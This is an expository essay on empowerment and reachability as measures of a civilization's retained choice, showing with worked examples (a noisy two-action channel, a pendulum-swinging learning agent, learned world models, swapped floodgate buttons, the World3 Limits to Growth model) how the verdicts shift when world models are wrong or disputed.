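# Measuring a civilization's empowerment when world models disagree

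## What empowerment and reachability measure, and where the world model enters

Empowerment and reachability measure how much an agent can still bring about from its current state. Reachability is the older measure and belongs to control theory and computer science. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a motive for a robot or simulated organism that has no particular task. Such an agent should prefer states in which its actions make a large difference to what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment quantifies that sort of preparedness.

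In principle, the same measures apply to humanity as a whole. AI systems may take over much of the work by which people now run economies and governments, and writers on this AI transition disagree about whether it would leave humanity with more choices or fewer. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want a quantitative measure of human power because people can lose control through many small, unremarkable transfers. A measure alone won't settle the disagreement, because computing it requires a description of how the world responds to action, and that description is often what is in dispute.

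### From a world model to a number of bits

A world model here consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The rule depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds its theory of power on the same components.

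Now fix a starting state and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the calculation runs. Write A for the actions the agent takes up to the horizon and S′ for the state at the end. Empowerment is

E = max over p(A) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the final state before learning what the agent did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, called mutual information, is how much learning the agent's actions reduces that uncertainty. It depends on how the agent picks its actions (it is zero if the agent always does the same thing), so the definition takes the maximum over all probability distributions on actions. Salge and colleagues stress that the maximising distribution does not predict behaviour. Someone who could leave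 the house but never does has the same empowerment as a neighbour who goes out every day.

If an agent has two actions, each intended to produce a different state, each might produce its intended state 90% of the time and the other state 10% of the time. The action then carries the most information about the final state when the agent chooses each action half the time. The final state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and about 0.47 bits remain once the action is known. Empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits. Without noise, it would be 1 bit.

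In a deterministic world every action has one outcome, so knowing the action leaves no uncertainty and H(S′ | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the largest value that H(S′) can take. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can achieve this by choosing evenly among the outcomes it can reach. With N reachable outcomes the entropy is log₂ N, so eight reachable states give 3 bits, sixteen give 4, and an agent with only one possible future has 0. The standard illustration is a maze in which the agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but many end in the same square, and empowerment counts each square once. On an open floor the agent can reach only 61 squares, which gives about 5.9 bits, and walls reduce the number further.

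The original definition of empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive through its sensors. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on an endless grid with four moves. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it has no idea, because it then can't predict what it will observe after any move. The first papers on empowerment assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the world. A civilization sees less than that, and may not notice that it has lost an option until it tries to use it.

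The horizon is also a choice, which Turner and colleagues call arbitrary. They construct a small environment in which empowerment alternates depending on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never settles on a long-run value. They also show that two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way, because the usual definition counts only where the agent ends up.

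Reachability concerns a particular target state or set of states. In its yes-or-no form, a target is reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from the present state. In its graded form, reachability is the probability of getting there, usually under the best available course of action and before some deadline. (A stricter related concept, the viability kernel, is the set of states from which some course of action keeps a system within chosen limits forever.) In a deterministic world, reachability and empowerment nearly coincide, since empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, but empowerment doesn't specify a target.

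A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, with a machine as assistant. If the machine blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on them, the person has 9 bits of empowerment, counted over whole trajectories. If it freezes the switches and makes all four goals reachable, the person has about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first option. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead score power by a person's chances of attaining a range of goals. "Retained choice" here means how much a civilization can still bring about, by whichever of these measures the analyst has picked.

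### The number belongs to the model

All of these quantities are computed from the transition probabilities. Salge and colleagues point out that to compute its empowerment, an agent needs only a causal model of how its own actions change what it will later observe, not an understanding of the whole world. In their earlier introduction, they note that an agent computes only an approximation of its own empowerment, which a poor world model can skew. Its actual empowerment depends on its body and on the world.

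Turner and colleagues give a case in which a gap in an agent's model reverses the ranking of two options, even though the environment stays the same. The agent can go left or right. On the left, half of a gigantic number of actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right there are three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of that gigantic number, and every other action leads to the third. With complete knowledge, going right is better because it offers three outcomes (about 1.6 bits), while going left offers two (1 bit). An agent that has learned the environment by trying actions at random will almost certainly not have found the two rare actions. In its model, going right leads to a single outcome (0 bits) and going left still leads to two, so left is better. Turner and colleagues use their own measure of power, an average over many goals,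 but counting end states gives the same reversal.

### When the agent is a civilization

Unlike a maze-walker, a civilization is billions of people along with their firms and states. An analyst who treats it as one agent counts futures that come about only if all of them act together. Adding up individuals' empowerment doesn't obviously work either, since one person's gain can be another's loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses how an AI assistant can come to favour actions that raise its user's empowerment and lower a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint that found measurable losses to a bystander in 27 to 56% of procedurally generated environments. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead define every group's collective power by what its members could attain together.

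Empowerment also depends on the list of actions. Over T steps, it can't exceed T times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, so whoever writes the list sets the upper limit. The maze's five moves were beyond dispute, but analysts can disagree about which actions are available to humanity. An analyst who includes a worldwide halt to AI development will count futures that an analyst who thinks it politically impossible leaves out.

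A civilization goes through the AI transition only once, so nobody can estimate the transition probabilities by repeating it. Having a single run also changes what the bits mean, because channel capacity (the quantity in information theory that empowerment borrows) measures what a channel can carry over many uses. Over thousands of tries, the agent with 0.53 bits could send messages reliably at that rate. With a single try, it has a 90% chance of getting what it wants, and it would be odd to call that half a choice. The number keeps a plain meaning for one run only in a deterministic model, where it is a count of distinct futures.

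Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no empowerment calculation for a real civilization, though one may exist on the wider web or in online forums, which the searches did not cover. The nearest results are not very close. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) computes the empowerment of one site in an idealised lattice whose sites influence one another, not the empowerment of the whole lattice. A site has 1 bit if its action makes any difference to what follows and 0 otherwise, and the average is highest when the coupling is strong and most sites are aligned. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) does deal with civilizations, and projects that humanity will cross the information threshold for a "Type II" civilization, one that commands the energy of its star, around 2274. But its information scale counts the data that a civilization can store, process and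 transmit, so people with vast archives and no remaining influence over their future would score highly.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model and the world. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) lists poor judgments about parameters, other differences between model and world, and uncertainty over how other actors will behave. For measures of retained choice, splitting the differences in structure further into wrong causal links and missing variables helps, because the two affect the number of bits differently.

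A model can have the correct structure but the wrong value for a parameter. In the example with two noisy actions, a success rate of 0.9 gave 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the true rate is 0.6, empowerment is only 0.03 bits.

A world model can omit a causal link or get its direction wrong. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and an analyst with only a record of past events can't always tell which. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment using probabilities under intervention, which describe what follows when the agent sets its action rather than what usually accompanies that action. An analyst who notices that well-governed countries adopt a technology early, and wrongly concludes that the technology causes good government, will count futures that adopting it does not make reachable.

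Leaving out a state variable is harder to notice. Suppose a lever works normally in half of all situations and in reverse in the other half. If the state records which situation holds, each lever position has a known effect and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the model omits the situation and averages over it, each position leads to each result half the time, and the agent has 0 bits. Such averaging can lower empowerment but never raise it. However, people who omit a variable often implicitly assume that it stays constant, which can make empowerment look higher than it is. For example, a fishing model with no variable for the stock of fish makes every future catch look available.

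Human behavior is mathematically part of the transition probabilities, but it deserves separate treatment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot by averaging over the robot's likely actions, so a different guess about the robot changes the transition probabilities. For a civilization, the guesses are about voters, companies and governments. What the agent itself could manage also matters. Turner and colleagues observe that some course of action has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that where a measure of human power relies on a model of the human, their results apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

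### When people can't agree on the model

Misspecification is a mismatch between a model and the world, while deep uncertainty is a condition of the people who have to choose a model. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" when analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the main driving forces relate to one another, what probabilities to put on the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) calls these model, parameter and objective uncertainty. A group can agree on a wrong model, which is misspecification without deep uncertainty, or disagree over several models even though one of them is right.

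Such disagreement also arises about the near future. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) finds it in central banks, which set interest rates without agreement on how best to represent the economy. Policymakers may agree about a shock but disagree about how it will spread, or agree on both but disagree about whether inflation is worse than unemployment.

Empowerment avoids only part of the dispute over values. It doesn't depend on which future anyone prefers, but somebody still has to decide which differences between states count, as the seven useless switches show. It doesn't avoid a dispute over the world model.

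Lempert and colleagues describe the aim of long-term policy analysis as finding near-term actions that shape the options open to future generations, which is close to the idea of retained choice. In their own analysis, they list the available actions, the outside uncertainties, the measures of success and the relationships among them separately, so an analyst can change the relationships while keeping the actions and measures fixed.

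### One decision under two models

In an invented example, a civilization can deploy AI quickly or gradually, and an analyst wants to know which course leaves more futures attainable at a fifty-year horizon. Every transition is deterministic, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of attainable end states.

Under model A, people keep control of the systems they deploy. Quick deployment makes them capable enough to settle five large yes-or-no questions either way, such as whether to live on other planets, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible end states, or 5 bits. With gradual deployment, they can settle only two of the questions by the horizon, which gives 4 end states, or 2 bits.

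Under model B, quick deployment makes people permanently dependent on the systems. Every later action leads to the same end state, so empowerment is 0 bits. Gradual deployment doesn't cause this dependence, and the same 4 end states remain reachable as before.

| | Model A: people keep control | Model B: dependence is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy quickly | 32 end states, 5 bits | 1 end state, 0 bits |
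| Deploy gradually | 4 end states, 2 bits | 4 end states, 2 bits |

An analyst who uses model A ranks quick deployment first by 3 bits, while an analyst who uses model B ranks gradual deployment first by 2 bits, even though both use the same options, horizon and measure. A verdict is the ranking that a measure gives under one world model. This example is a reversal, which is a change of verdict that comes only from replacing the model.

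Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about transitions, specifically whether a state of dependence exists and whether any action leads out of it. The dispute is about a missing state variable if model A has no variable for dependence, and about a causal link if model A includes both dependence and a way back from it. A model less drastic than B can also reverse the ranking. Quick deployment ranks higher as long as it leaves at least five end states, so it stays ahead if dependence destroys 27 of the 32 futures but falls behind if dependence destroys 29.

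A planner who can't choose between A and B might weigh the two or guard against the worse, and those rules may pick different options. Waiting for evidence during gradual deployment wouldn't help, because both models predict the same results for that course. Only quick deployment would show which model is right, and if it is B, nobody would be able to act on that evidence.

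## How a machine that learns its own model scores what it does not know

In the example of quick and gradual deployment, each analyst had a complete world model. A machine that learns from experience has a model with gaps, but it must still score empowerment in places it has never been. It can fill those gaps in two opposite ways, so the same gap can raise or lower the score.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, built an agent that learns its own model. Earlier work on empowerment mostly used small grid worlds and supplied the transition probabilities in advance, whereas this agent starts with no information about how its world behaves. It learns with Gaussian processes, which fit a smooth function to the data and give a prediction for any new input, along with a variance that is larger where data are scarce.

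### The pendulum experiment

The agent controls a simulated pole with a motor at one end. The pole starts out hanging down, and the motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to gather energy. The state is the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the agent can apply five different torques. It has ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of torque and state variable. Each predicts how much its variable will change in the next fifth of a second under that torque.

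With five actions and a horizon of three steps, the agent can choose among 5³ = 125 action sequences. Empowerment therefore can't exceed log₂ 125, or about 7 bits, and it reaches that limit only if all 125 sequences lead to results that the agent can tell apart. To look three steps ahead, the agent feeds its best guess for one step into the prediction for the next and ignores the uncertainty in that guess. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the total uncertainty but consider the error negligible at such short horizons. The error would matter much more over fifty years of history.

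The agent then repeats the following loop:

1. It observes the current state and predicts the next state for each of the five torques.
2. It computes the three-step empowerment of each predicted state, using the model it has learned so far.
3. It raises each score according to how uncertain the prediction in step 1 was.
4. It applies the torque with the highest adjusted score and records what happens.
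5. After every ten records, it refits the Gaussian processes.

The rule in step 3 is

adjusted score = c + u × (log₂ N − c),

where c is the computed empowerment and N is the number of action sequences, here 125. The weight u is the variance of the one-step prediction, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value the fitted model allows and 1 is the highest. Suppose an unfamiliar state has a computed empowerment of 2 bits and u is 0.5. Its adjusted score is 2 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 4.5 bits, so the agent prefers it to a familiar state with 4 bits. When u is 1, the computed empowerment drops out altogether and the state gets the full 7 bits, as though all 125 sequences led somewhere different. Nobody has any reason to think that they do. The 7 bits are an upper limit on what the agent might find, and the point of using them is to make the agent go and look. As the predictions improve, u falls and the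 score returns to the computed value.

The agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps, within its first 500-step episode, and its behavior settled after 3 episodes. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a common learning algorithm that also favors unvisited states but has an explicit goal, here getting the pole upright as fast as possible. RMAX needed 23 episodes with a coarse grid over the state space and 165 with the finest grid.

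The comparison isn't entirely even, because RMAX had to learn the goal as well as the dynamics, and it used a grid, which doesn't generalize from one cell to the next as a Gaussian process does. Once RMAX had learned, it did somewhat better at the stated goal than the empowerment-driven agent. The task also happened to suit that agent, because the upright position has high empowerment. Jung and colleagues point out that the agent wouldn't have sought to balance the pole at an oblique angle.

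The adjustment relies on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be badly wrong. Jung and colleagues explain that they couldn't use Gaussian processes to learn RMAX's goal because the cost is the same everywhere except in a very small region around the upright position. After sampling only the flat part, a Gaussian process would soon predict with great confidence that the cost is flat everywhere, and an agent exploring by uncertainty would then stop looking. A rare feature of the dynamics could stay hidden in the same way, and a bonus for uncertainty would not help because the machine would already be confident in its predictions.

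### The same ignorance counted as noise

Salge and colleagues describe the opposite effect. If a machine represents its ignorance as noise, each action appears to lead to a wide spread of outcomes, and empowerment falls just as it does with real noise. They discuss an experiment in which an AIBO robot dog moved its head and learned how the movements affected its camera readings. If such a robot groups together situations in which the same movement has different effects, it computes a lower empowerment.

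The pendulum experiment shows both effects. Prediction variance enters the calculation of c, so ignorance first lowers a state's computed empowerment, and step 3 then raises it towards 7 bits. Without step 3, the agent would tend to avoid the places it knew least about. Salge and colleagues describe this problem in later work: an agent may avoid a state that seems noisy only because the agent has hardly explored it. Exploring the state and updating the model would increase its empowerment in the long run, but the agent may be unable to tell randomness in the world from gaps in its model.

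The optimistic score is useful for deciding what to try next. The agent tends to correct the score's mistakes by visiting overrated states and finding out what is there, but it has to survive those visits. The pendulum can't break, and the simulation reset it to its starting position every 500 steps. Jung and colleagues also simulated a bicycle that can't get up after it falls, so every action then leads to the same state and empowerment is zero. They gave the agent the correct model for that task. An agent that had to learn to ride using the optimistic score might rate an unfamiliar lean close to the maximum, try it, and fall.

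The pessimistic score measures how much an agent can reliably bring about now, given what it knows. It is misleadingly low when a little exploration would remove the apparent noise, and it can stay low because an agent that avoids low-scoring situations never collects the data that would raise their scores. It is also misleading when it reflects an analyst's ignorance rather than the agent's. An analyst who doesn't understand a country's institutions might treat their workings as noise and compute low empowerment for people who know how to use them.

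Thin data can push a score up or down even if nobody has chosen a rule. When analysts sort continuous outcomes into too many bins for the data they have, each action may appear to have exactly one outcome, different from all the others. Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment then reaches its maximum everywhere and becomes meaningless. For example, a lamp might turn red or green at random whichever of two buttons someone presses. If the person tries each button once and happens to see different colors, a model built on those two presses gives them 1 bit of control over the lamp, even though they have none.

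A method that Salge and colleagues use for deterministic worlds errs in the other direction, underestimating empowerment. It tries a random sample of action sequences and counts the states they reach, so any state the sample misses is treated as unreachable. One of their test cases has ten reachable states, but 91% of action sequences lead to the same one and 1% lead to each of the others. By their formula, 50 samples will find about 4.6 of the ten states on average, which gives an empowerment of roughly 2.2 bits instead of the correct 3.3.

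Even with a perfect model of a continuous world, someone has to decide how much noise to add. Without noise, almost every action sequence ends in at least a slightly different state, so a machine that can detect every difference gives every state the maximum empowerment score. Jung and colleagues therefore added noise by hand in their tests with known dynamics. All states still score close to the maximum if the noise is too weak, while too much noise makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart. They had no general method for choosing the amount, so they found it by trial and error for each task.

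### Better models, higher scores

A score can also change a lot while the agent's real options stay the same. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, August 2026) measured empowerment in learned world models for simulated control tasks. In these models, one neural network compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and another predicts how the agent's actions will change that list. A planner then searches the predictions for actions that should reach a goal.

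To estimate empowerment, Wu and colleagues start from 32 points in recordings of expert behavior. At each point, they make 64 random changes to the expert's actions and let the model predict where each would lead five blocks of actions later. They then compare how far these predicted endpoints spread with how large the model's own prediction errors are. If the latent state were a single number, the estimate would be

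½ log₂(1 + S/E),

where S is the variance of the endpoints and E is the variance of the errors. If S is 15 and E is 1, the result is 2 bits. A worse model of the same robot, with an error variance of 5, gives 1 bit. This is the pessimistic convention, with the model's error as the noise. Wu and colleagues measure the errors' directions over one step and assume that they stay about the same over the full horizon. They didn't test this, and they note that if it is false, their estimates are biased in a way that their experiments can't detect.

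They computed the score for many versions of the models saved at different stages of training and compared it with how often the planner succeeded. The tasks were PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place), Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) and Two-Room (navigating between rooms). In each task, the score tracked success closely up to a threshold and much more weakly above it. The thresholds are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

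| Task | Threshold | Correlation with success below it | Correlation with success above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 129 nats | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Reacher | 65 nats | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Two-Room | 59 nats | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Only the learned model changes between saved versions, while the agent and the task stay the same. The score therefore rises during training because the model gets better at telling the effects of the agent's actions apart, not because the agent gains options. Taken literally, a score of 129 nats would mean that an agent pushing a block around a screen has about 10⁵⁶ distinguishable futures, which is implausible as a count of its choices.

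Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough of this capacity for its task, but that more helps little. They cap the score at 82 nats for all tasks and multiply it by two other factors to get the VIScore. One factor is whether the model's predictions are accurate enough for the task's margin of error. The other is how often a search finds actions that, according to the model, would get closer to a place than the actions that really got there. A model can have a low average error and still predict such false shortcuts, which a planner will then follow. Empowerment probably has the same problem, because it is also a maximum over a model's predictions, so an outcome that exists only in the model can raise it.

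The unadjusted scores also don't compare well across tasks. On models that Wu and colleagues held out when setting the cap, empowerment's rank correlation with success was between 0.73 and 0.86 within each task, but only 0.49 when they pooled the tasks, compared with 0.91 for the VIScore. On models built by four other methods, the pooled correlations were 0.12 for empowerment and 0.75 for the VIScore. Capping doesn't always help. In a maze task where the typical score was only about 20 nats, uncapped empowerment ranked models as well as the VIScore did and predicted their success rates slightly better.

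In a fourth task, a gripper had to pick up a cube, and the typical score was 236 nats, far above the cap. Neither empowerment nor the VIScore usefully predicted success there, partly because the success rates varied too little. Wu and colleagues point out that success depends on whether the gripper closes on the cube, which none of their three factors measures.

### Two models with the controls swapped

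A person can also have two perfectly precise models and not know which is true. Suppose two buttons control a floodgate. In the first model, the left button opens the gate and the right button closes it. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Each button has one certain effect under either model, so the person has 1 bit of control under each.

If the person thinks the two models are equally likely, then as far as they can tell each button has a 50% chance of opening the gate, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. Their choice of button still affects the gate, but they can't use it to get the result they want. At odds of 75 to 25 they have 0.19 bits, at 90 to 10 about 0.53, and at 99 to 1 about 0.92. The figure for 90 to 10 is the same as for an action that works 90% of the time, but an unreliable action keeps failing about one time in ten, while a person who believes the wrong wiring diagram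 fails every time until they notice.

The result depends on whether we average the scores or the models. Both models give a score of 1 bit, so the average score is also 1 bit, and even a cautious rule that uses the lowest score would not reveal a problem. Averaging the models before computing empowerment gives 0 bits, as it did for the lever that works in reverse half the time. Partial knowledge, such as a label on the buttons that is right nine times out of ten, would raise the person's empowerment from 0 to 0.53 bits without any change to the gate.

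Power under every model doesn't imply power for someone who doesn't know which model is true. Suppose a civilization can choose between two policies. Two groups of experts agree that only one would keep people in control of their institutions, but they disagree about which. An analyst who checks each group's model separately will find that people can choose to stay in control under either model, even though they don't know which policy would achieve that.

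If the gate can close again, the person can press the left button, see what happens, and learn what both buttons do. With two presses, they can therefore put the gate in whichever position they like. The usual calculation still gives 0 bits for two presses at even odds, because it requires the agent to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment can be higher if the calculation lets the agent react to what it observes. But if opening the gate even once would permanently drain the reservoir, testing the wiring carries the same danger as testing quick deployment.

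## The Limits to Growth models and their sensitivity to assumptions

People who model the whole world a century ahead can't correct their models as quickly as the pendulum agent, which could do so after every ten observations. Others may act on their results long before anyone knows whether the model was right. The most famous example is World3, a computer model of population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows et al., 1972) used it to argue that if growth continued unchanged, population and industrial capacity would probably fall suddenly and uncontrollably within a hundred years. The book also argued that people could still create a stable world that met everyone's basic needs, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances would be.

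In World3 and its predecessor, World2, the user fixes the equations and constants, and the computer calculates one trajectory up to the year 2100. Neither model contains an agent that chooses among actions, so neither computes empowerment. But people used both models to say which futures humanity could still reach. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) quotes Meadows and colleagues as unable to say how long humanity could wait before it had "lost the chance for control" of its growth. In effect, they claimed that after some date no policy would lead to a stable world.

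### Why the standard run collapses

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built World2 in 1970 after a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials concerned about global problems. The model has five stocks: population, industrial capital, agricultural capital, natural resources and pollution. Every stock has an inflow and an outflow, such as births and deaths for population, except natural resources, which people only use up. Forrester checked World2 by running it from 1900 and comparing the results with history up to 1970.

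Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, then led the team that expanded World2 into World3. Brian Hayes translated World3 line by line into JavaScript, as he describes in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). He counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Only 12 of the equations update stocks, and they all have the same form:

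new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow).

Two reinforcing loops produce the growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital produces more output, part of which people invest in more capital. Deaths and the wearing out of capital counteract this growth.

The standard run has no major change in how people behave. In 1970 about 95% of the resources that existed in 1900 are still in the ground, but industry is growing exponentially and soon uses up much of the rest. As mines run out, companies must put more capital into obtaining resources, which leaves less to invest. Eventually capital wears out faster than investment can replace it, and industry shrinks. Farming and health care shrink too because they have come to depend on industry for fertilizer, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then falls as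 food and medical care run short.

The simulated society overshoots, meaning it grows past a level it can sustain, because people respond to limits late. Meadows and colleagues give the example of a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. An owner who waits until it covers half the pond has one day left to act. If it takes two days to find someone to cut the lily back, it will cover the whole pond before they arrive.

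Exponential growth also explains why extra resources help so little. The standard run starts from a supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use instead grew by 7% a year, which was the growth rate of world industrial output in the mid-1960s, the supply would last only about 42 years. Doubling it would add about nine. (World3 doesn't hold the growth rate constant, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

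Meadows and colleagues simulated a series of technological remedies, most of them starting in 1975. Growth ended before 2100 each time, but for different reasons.

| Assumptions added to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Double the resources | Pollution |
| Double the resources and cut the need for new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
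| The same, and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, and double farm yields | Pollution |
| Resource and pollution measures with perfect voluntary birth control, but no extra yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these measures | Depletion, pollution and food shortage together |

This is the main evidence *The Limits to Growth* gives for its claim that the model's basic behavior was too general for later revisions to change the broad conclusions much. The book also says that the model used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and left out wars and epidemics. Some runs avoided collapse, but these required people to stop population and industrial capital from growing.

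### The missing technology stock

The remedies in the table are mostly one-off improvements. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, an economy that doubles every ten years will be back to its original pollution level in twenty. If the improvement instead continues, so that pollution per unit of output falls by h percent a year while output grows by g percent, total pollution grows at roughly g − h percent a year and doesn't rise as long as h is at least g. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about whether technology can keep up with growth for a century.

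In "World Dynamics: A Note" (*Science*, August 1972), Robert Boyd added technology to World2 as a further stock that affects the others. Once he put in the optimists' assumptions, the model no longer collapsed. Such a change could reverse a ranking of policies. An analyst who wants to keep prosperous futures reachable would rank halting growth above continuing it under World2, but would have no reason to do so under Boyd's version.

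A run that includes an exponentially growing technology stock only restates the optimists' belief, because such a stock will eventually outrun any fixed limit. But leaving the stock out also assumes something about technology. *The geo-politics of resilience* reports the economist Mahbub ul-Haq's complaint that Meadows and colleagues had ruled out further rapid progress in an age of dramatic technological change.

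Meadows and colleagues did not represent technology as a single variable because birth control pills, high-yield grains and offshore drilling rigs affect different parts of the world system, and they wanted to model each one separately. They also had some evidence that improvements get harder. At a sugar plant, removing the first 30% of organic waste cost less than $1 a pound, but at 95% each further pound cost $60. Those costs were based on the equipment of the time, though, and the optimists expected better equipment.

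Critics had a similar disagreement with the team over social change. According to Hecox, they argued that people would react to local pollution and shortages long before a global collapse, and that the model left out this ability to adapt. He also notes that the critics didn't explain why societies would recognize a slowly developing problem in time. If people respond quickly, growth can level off near a limit, but if they take decades, it overshoots. World3 includes assumptions about these delays, which critics could dispute while accepting that the Earth is finite.

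### Three changes of 10 percent

P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh tested World3's constants in 1976. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, recount that they altered each constant by a small percentage and measured the effect on the main variables. Among the most sensitive were:

- the amount of industrial capital needed for each unit of yearly output;
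- the average lifetime of that capital;
- the share of industrial output that people consume.

The others included life expectancy, the length of women's reproductive lives, desired family size and the fertility of land. Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three constants by 10% each in 1975 was enough to prevent the population collapse.

One combination raised the capital needed per unit of output and the consumption share by 10%, and cut the lifetime of capital by 10%. All three changes slow industrial growth, so this combination is presumably the one that averts the collapse. Another made the opposite changes, which speed growth up. Further runs also changed reproductive lifetime and desired family size by 10%.

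An invented example shows how small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, people consume 40% of output and reinvest 30%, and capital lasts 20 years. The growth rate of capital is the reinvested share divided by the capital needed per unit of output, minus the fraction that wears out each year:

0.30/3 − 1/20 = 5% a year.

After the three changes, capital needed is $3.30, consumption is 44%, reinvestment is 26% and capital lasts 18 years:

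0.26/3.3 − 1/18 = 2.3% a year.

Capital now takes 30 years to double instead of 14. Growth is the difference between investment and wear, so modest errors in both can more than halve the growth rate, and the error compounds every year.

This sensitivity can be interpreted in two ways. If the constants describe facts that the modelers may have measured badly, the forecast of collapse is unreliable, since few people would claim to know the lifetime of the world's industrial capital to within 10%. But if they describe behavior that people can change, modest policies could lead to a better future, such as consuming more of what factories produce instead of building more factories. The 1975 date fits the second interpretation, because the constants keep their original values until then. The change is also in the direction Meadows and colleagues recommended, although 10% is far less than the complete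 halt they wanted.

A measure of retained choice depends heavily on which constants people control. If an analyst treats the consumption share as a choice, the model's equations give several reachable futures, whereas treating it as a fixed but uncertain number gives only one future, and the analyst is unsure what it is.

### A million runs

Heath and colleagues reprogrammed World3 to test how much errors in the inputs could affect its results overall. They ran the standard scenario a million times, drawing the constants at random from distributions around their original values. The standard deviation was 15 to 20% of a constant's value if the original team had based the constant on intuition or a single source, and 5 to 10% if it had three or more sources. Heath and colleagues admit that the widths they chose where data were sparse are essentially arbitrary.

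The standard deviation of world population across the runs rose to about 1.5 billion people, about a fifth of the standard run's peak of 7 billion. By 2030, 90% of the runs lay within a range of 3.76 billion people. Heath and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the 1970 population, which gives a maximum of 0.43. The corresponding maximum was 0.54 for industrial output per person and about 3.6 for pollution, the most uncertain variable.

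They nevertheless call the trends predictable, because more than 95% of runs had almost the same shape as the standard run. Their evidence for this is that the curves for different percentiles rise and fall together. This is weaker evidence than checking the shape of each run, since a percentile curve takes its values from different runs in different years. They also plotted 100 runs individually, and most followed a path like the standard run. In two of the 100, population rose slowly throughout, with no collapse.

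Vermeulen and de Jongh's result is compatible with this one. They looked for a combination of changes that would make a difference, while Heath and colleagues drew each constant independently, which makes any particular combination rare. If three constants each had a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all three would be off by at least 10% in the required directions is about 1 in 250. Other combinations can also avert collapse, and such combinations would be more common if errors in the constants tended to occur together. The million runs also include no policies, so a future that is improbable when nobody changes course may still be easy to reach on purpose.

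A result can also survive every change of constants because the equations guarantee it. Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*, describes an economic model called TEMPO, whose users found in 19 different countries that slower population growth raised income per person. They called the finding extremely robust. Brian Arthur and Geoffrey McNicoll traced it to the model's formula for output, which makes income per person proportional to

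(K/L)^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labor and α is often about 0.75. With that formula, doubling the number of workers without adding capital always cuts income per person, by about 16% if α is 0.75. Trying the model on a twentieth country would have given the same answer.

Resources in World3 can only decline, and the model has no separate sector for renewable ones, which Heath and colleagues say makes a collapse nearly certain. Drawing a million sets of constants tests for errors in the parameters, but not for a missing variable. Adding renewables might not prevent collapse, though. Heath and colleagues mention a 2012 energy model that includes them and still shows total energy production falling sharply after 2060.

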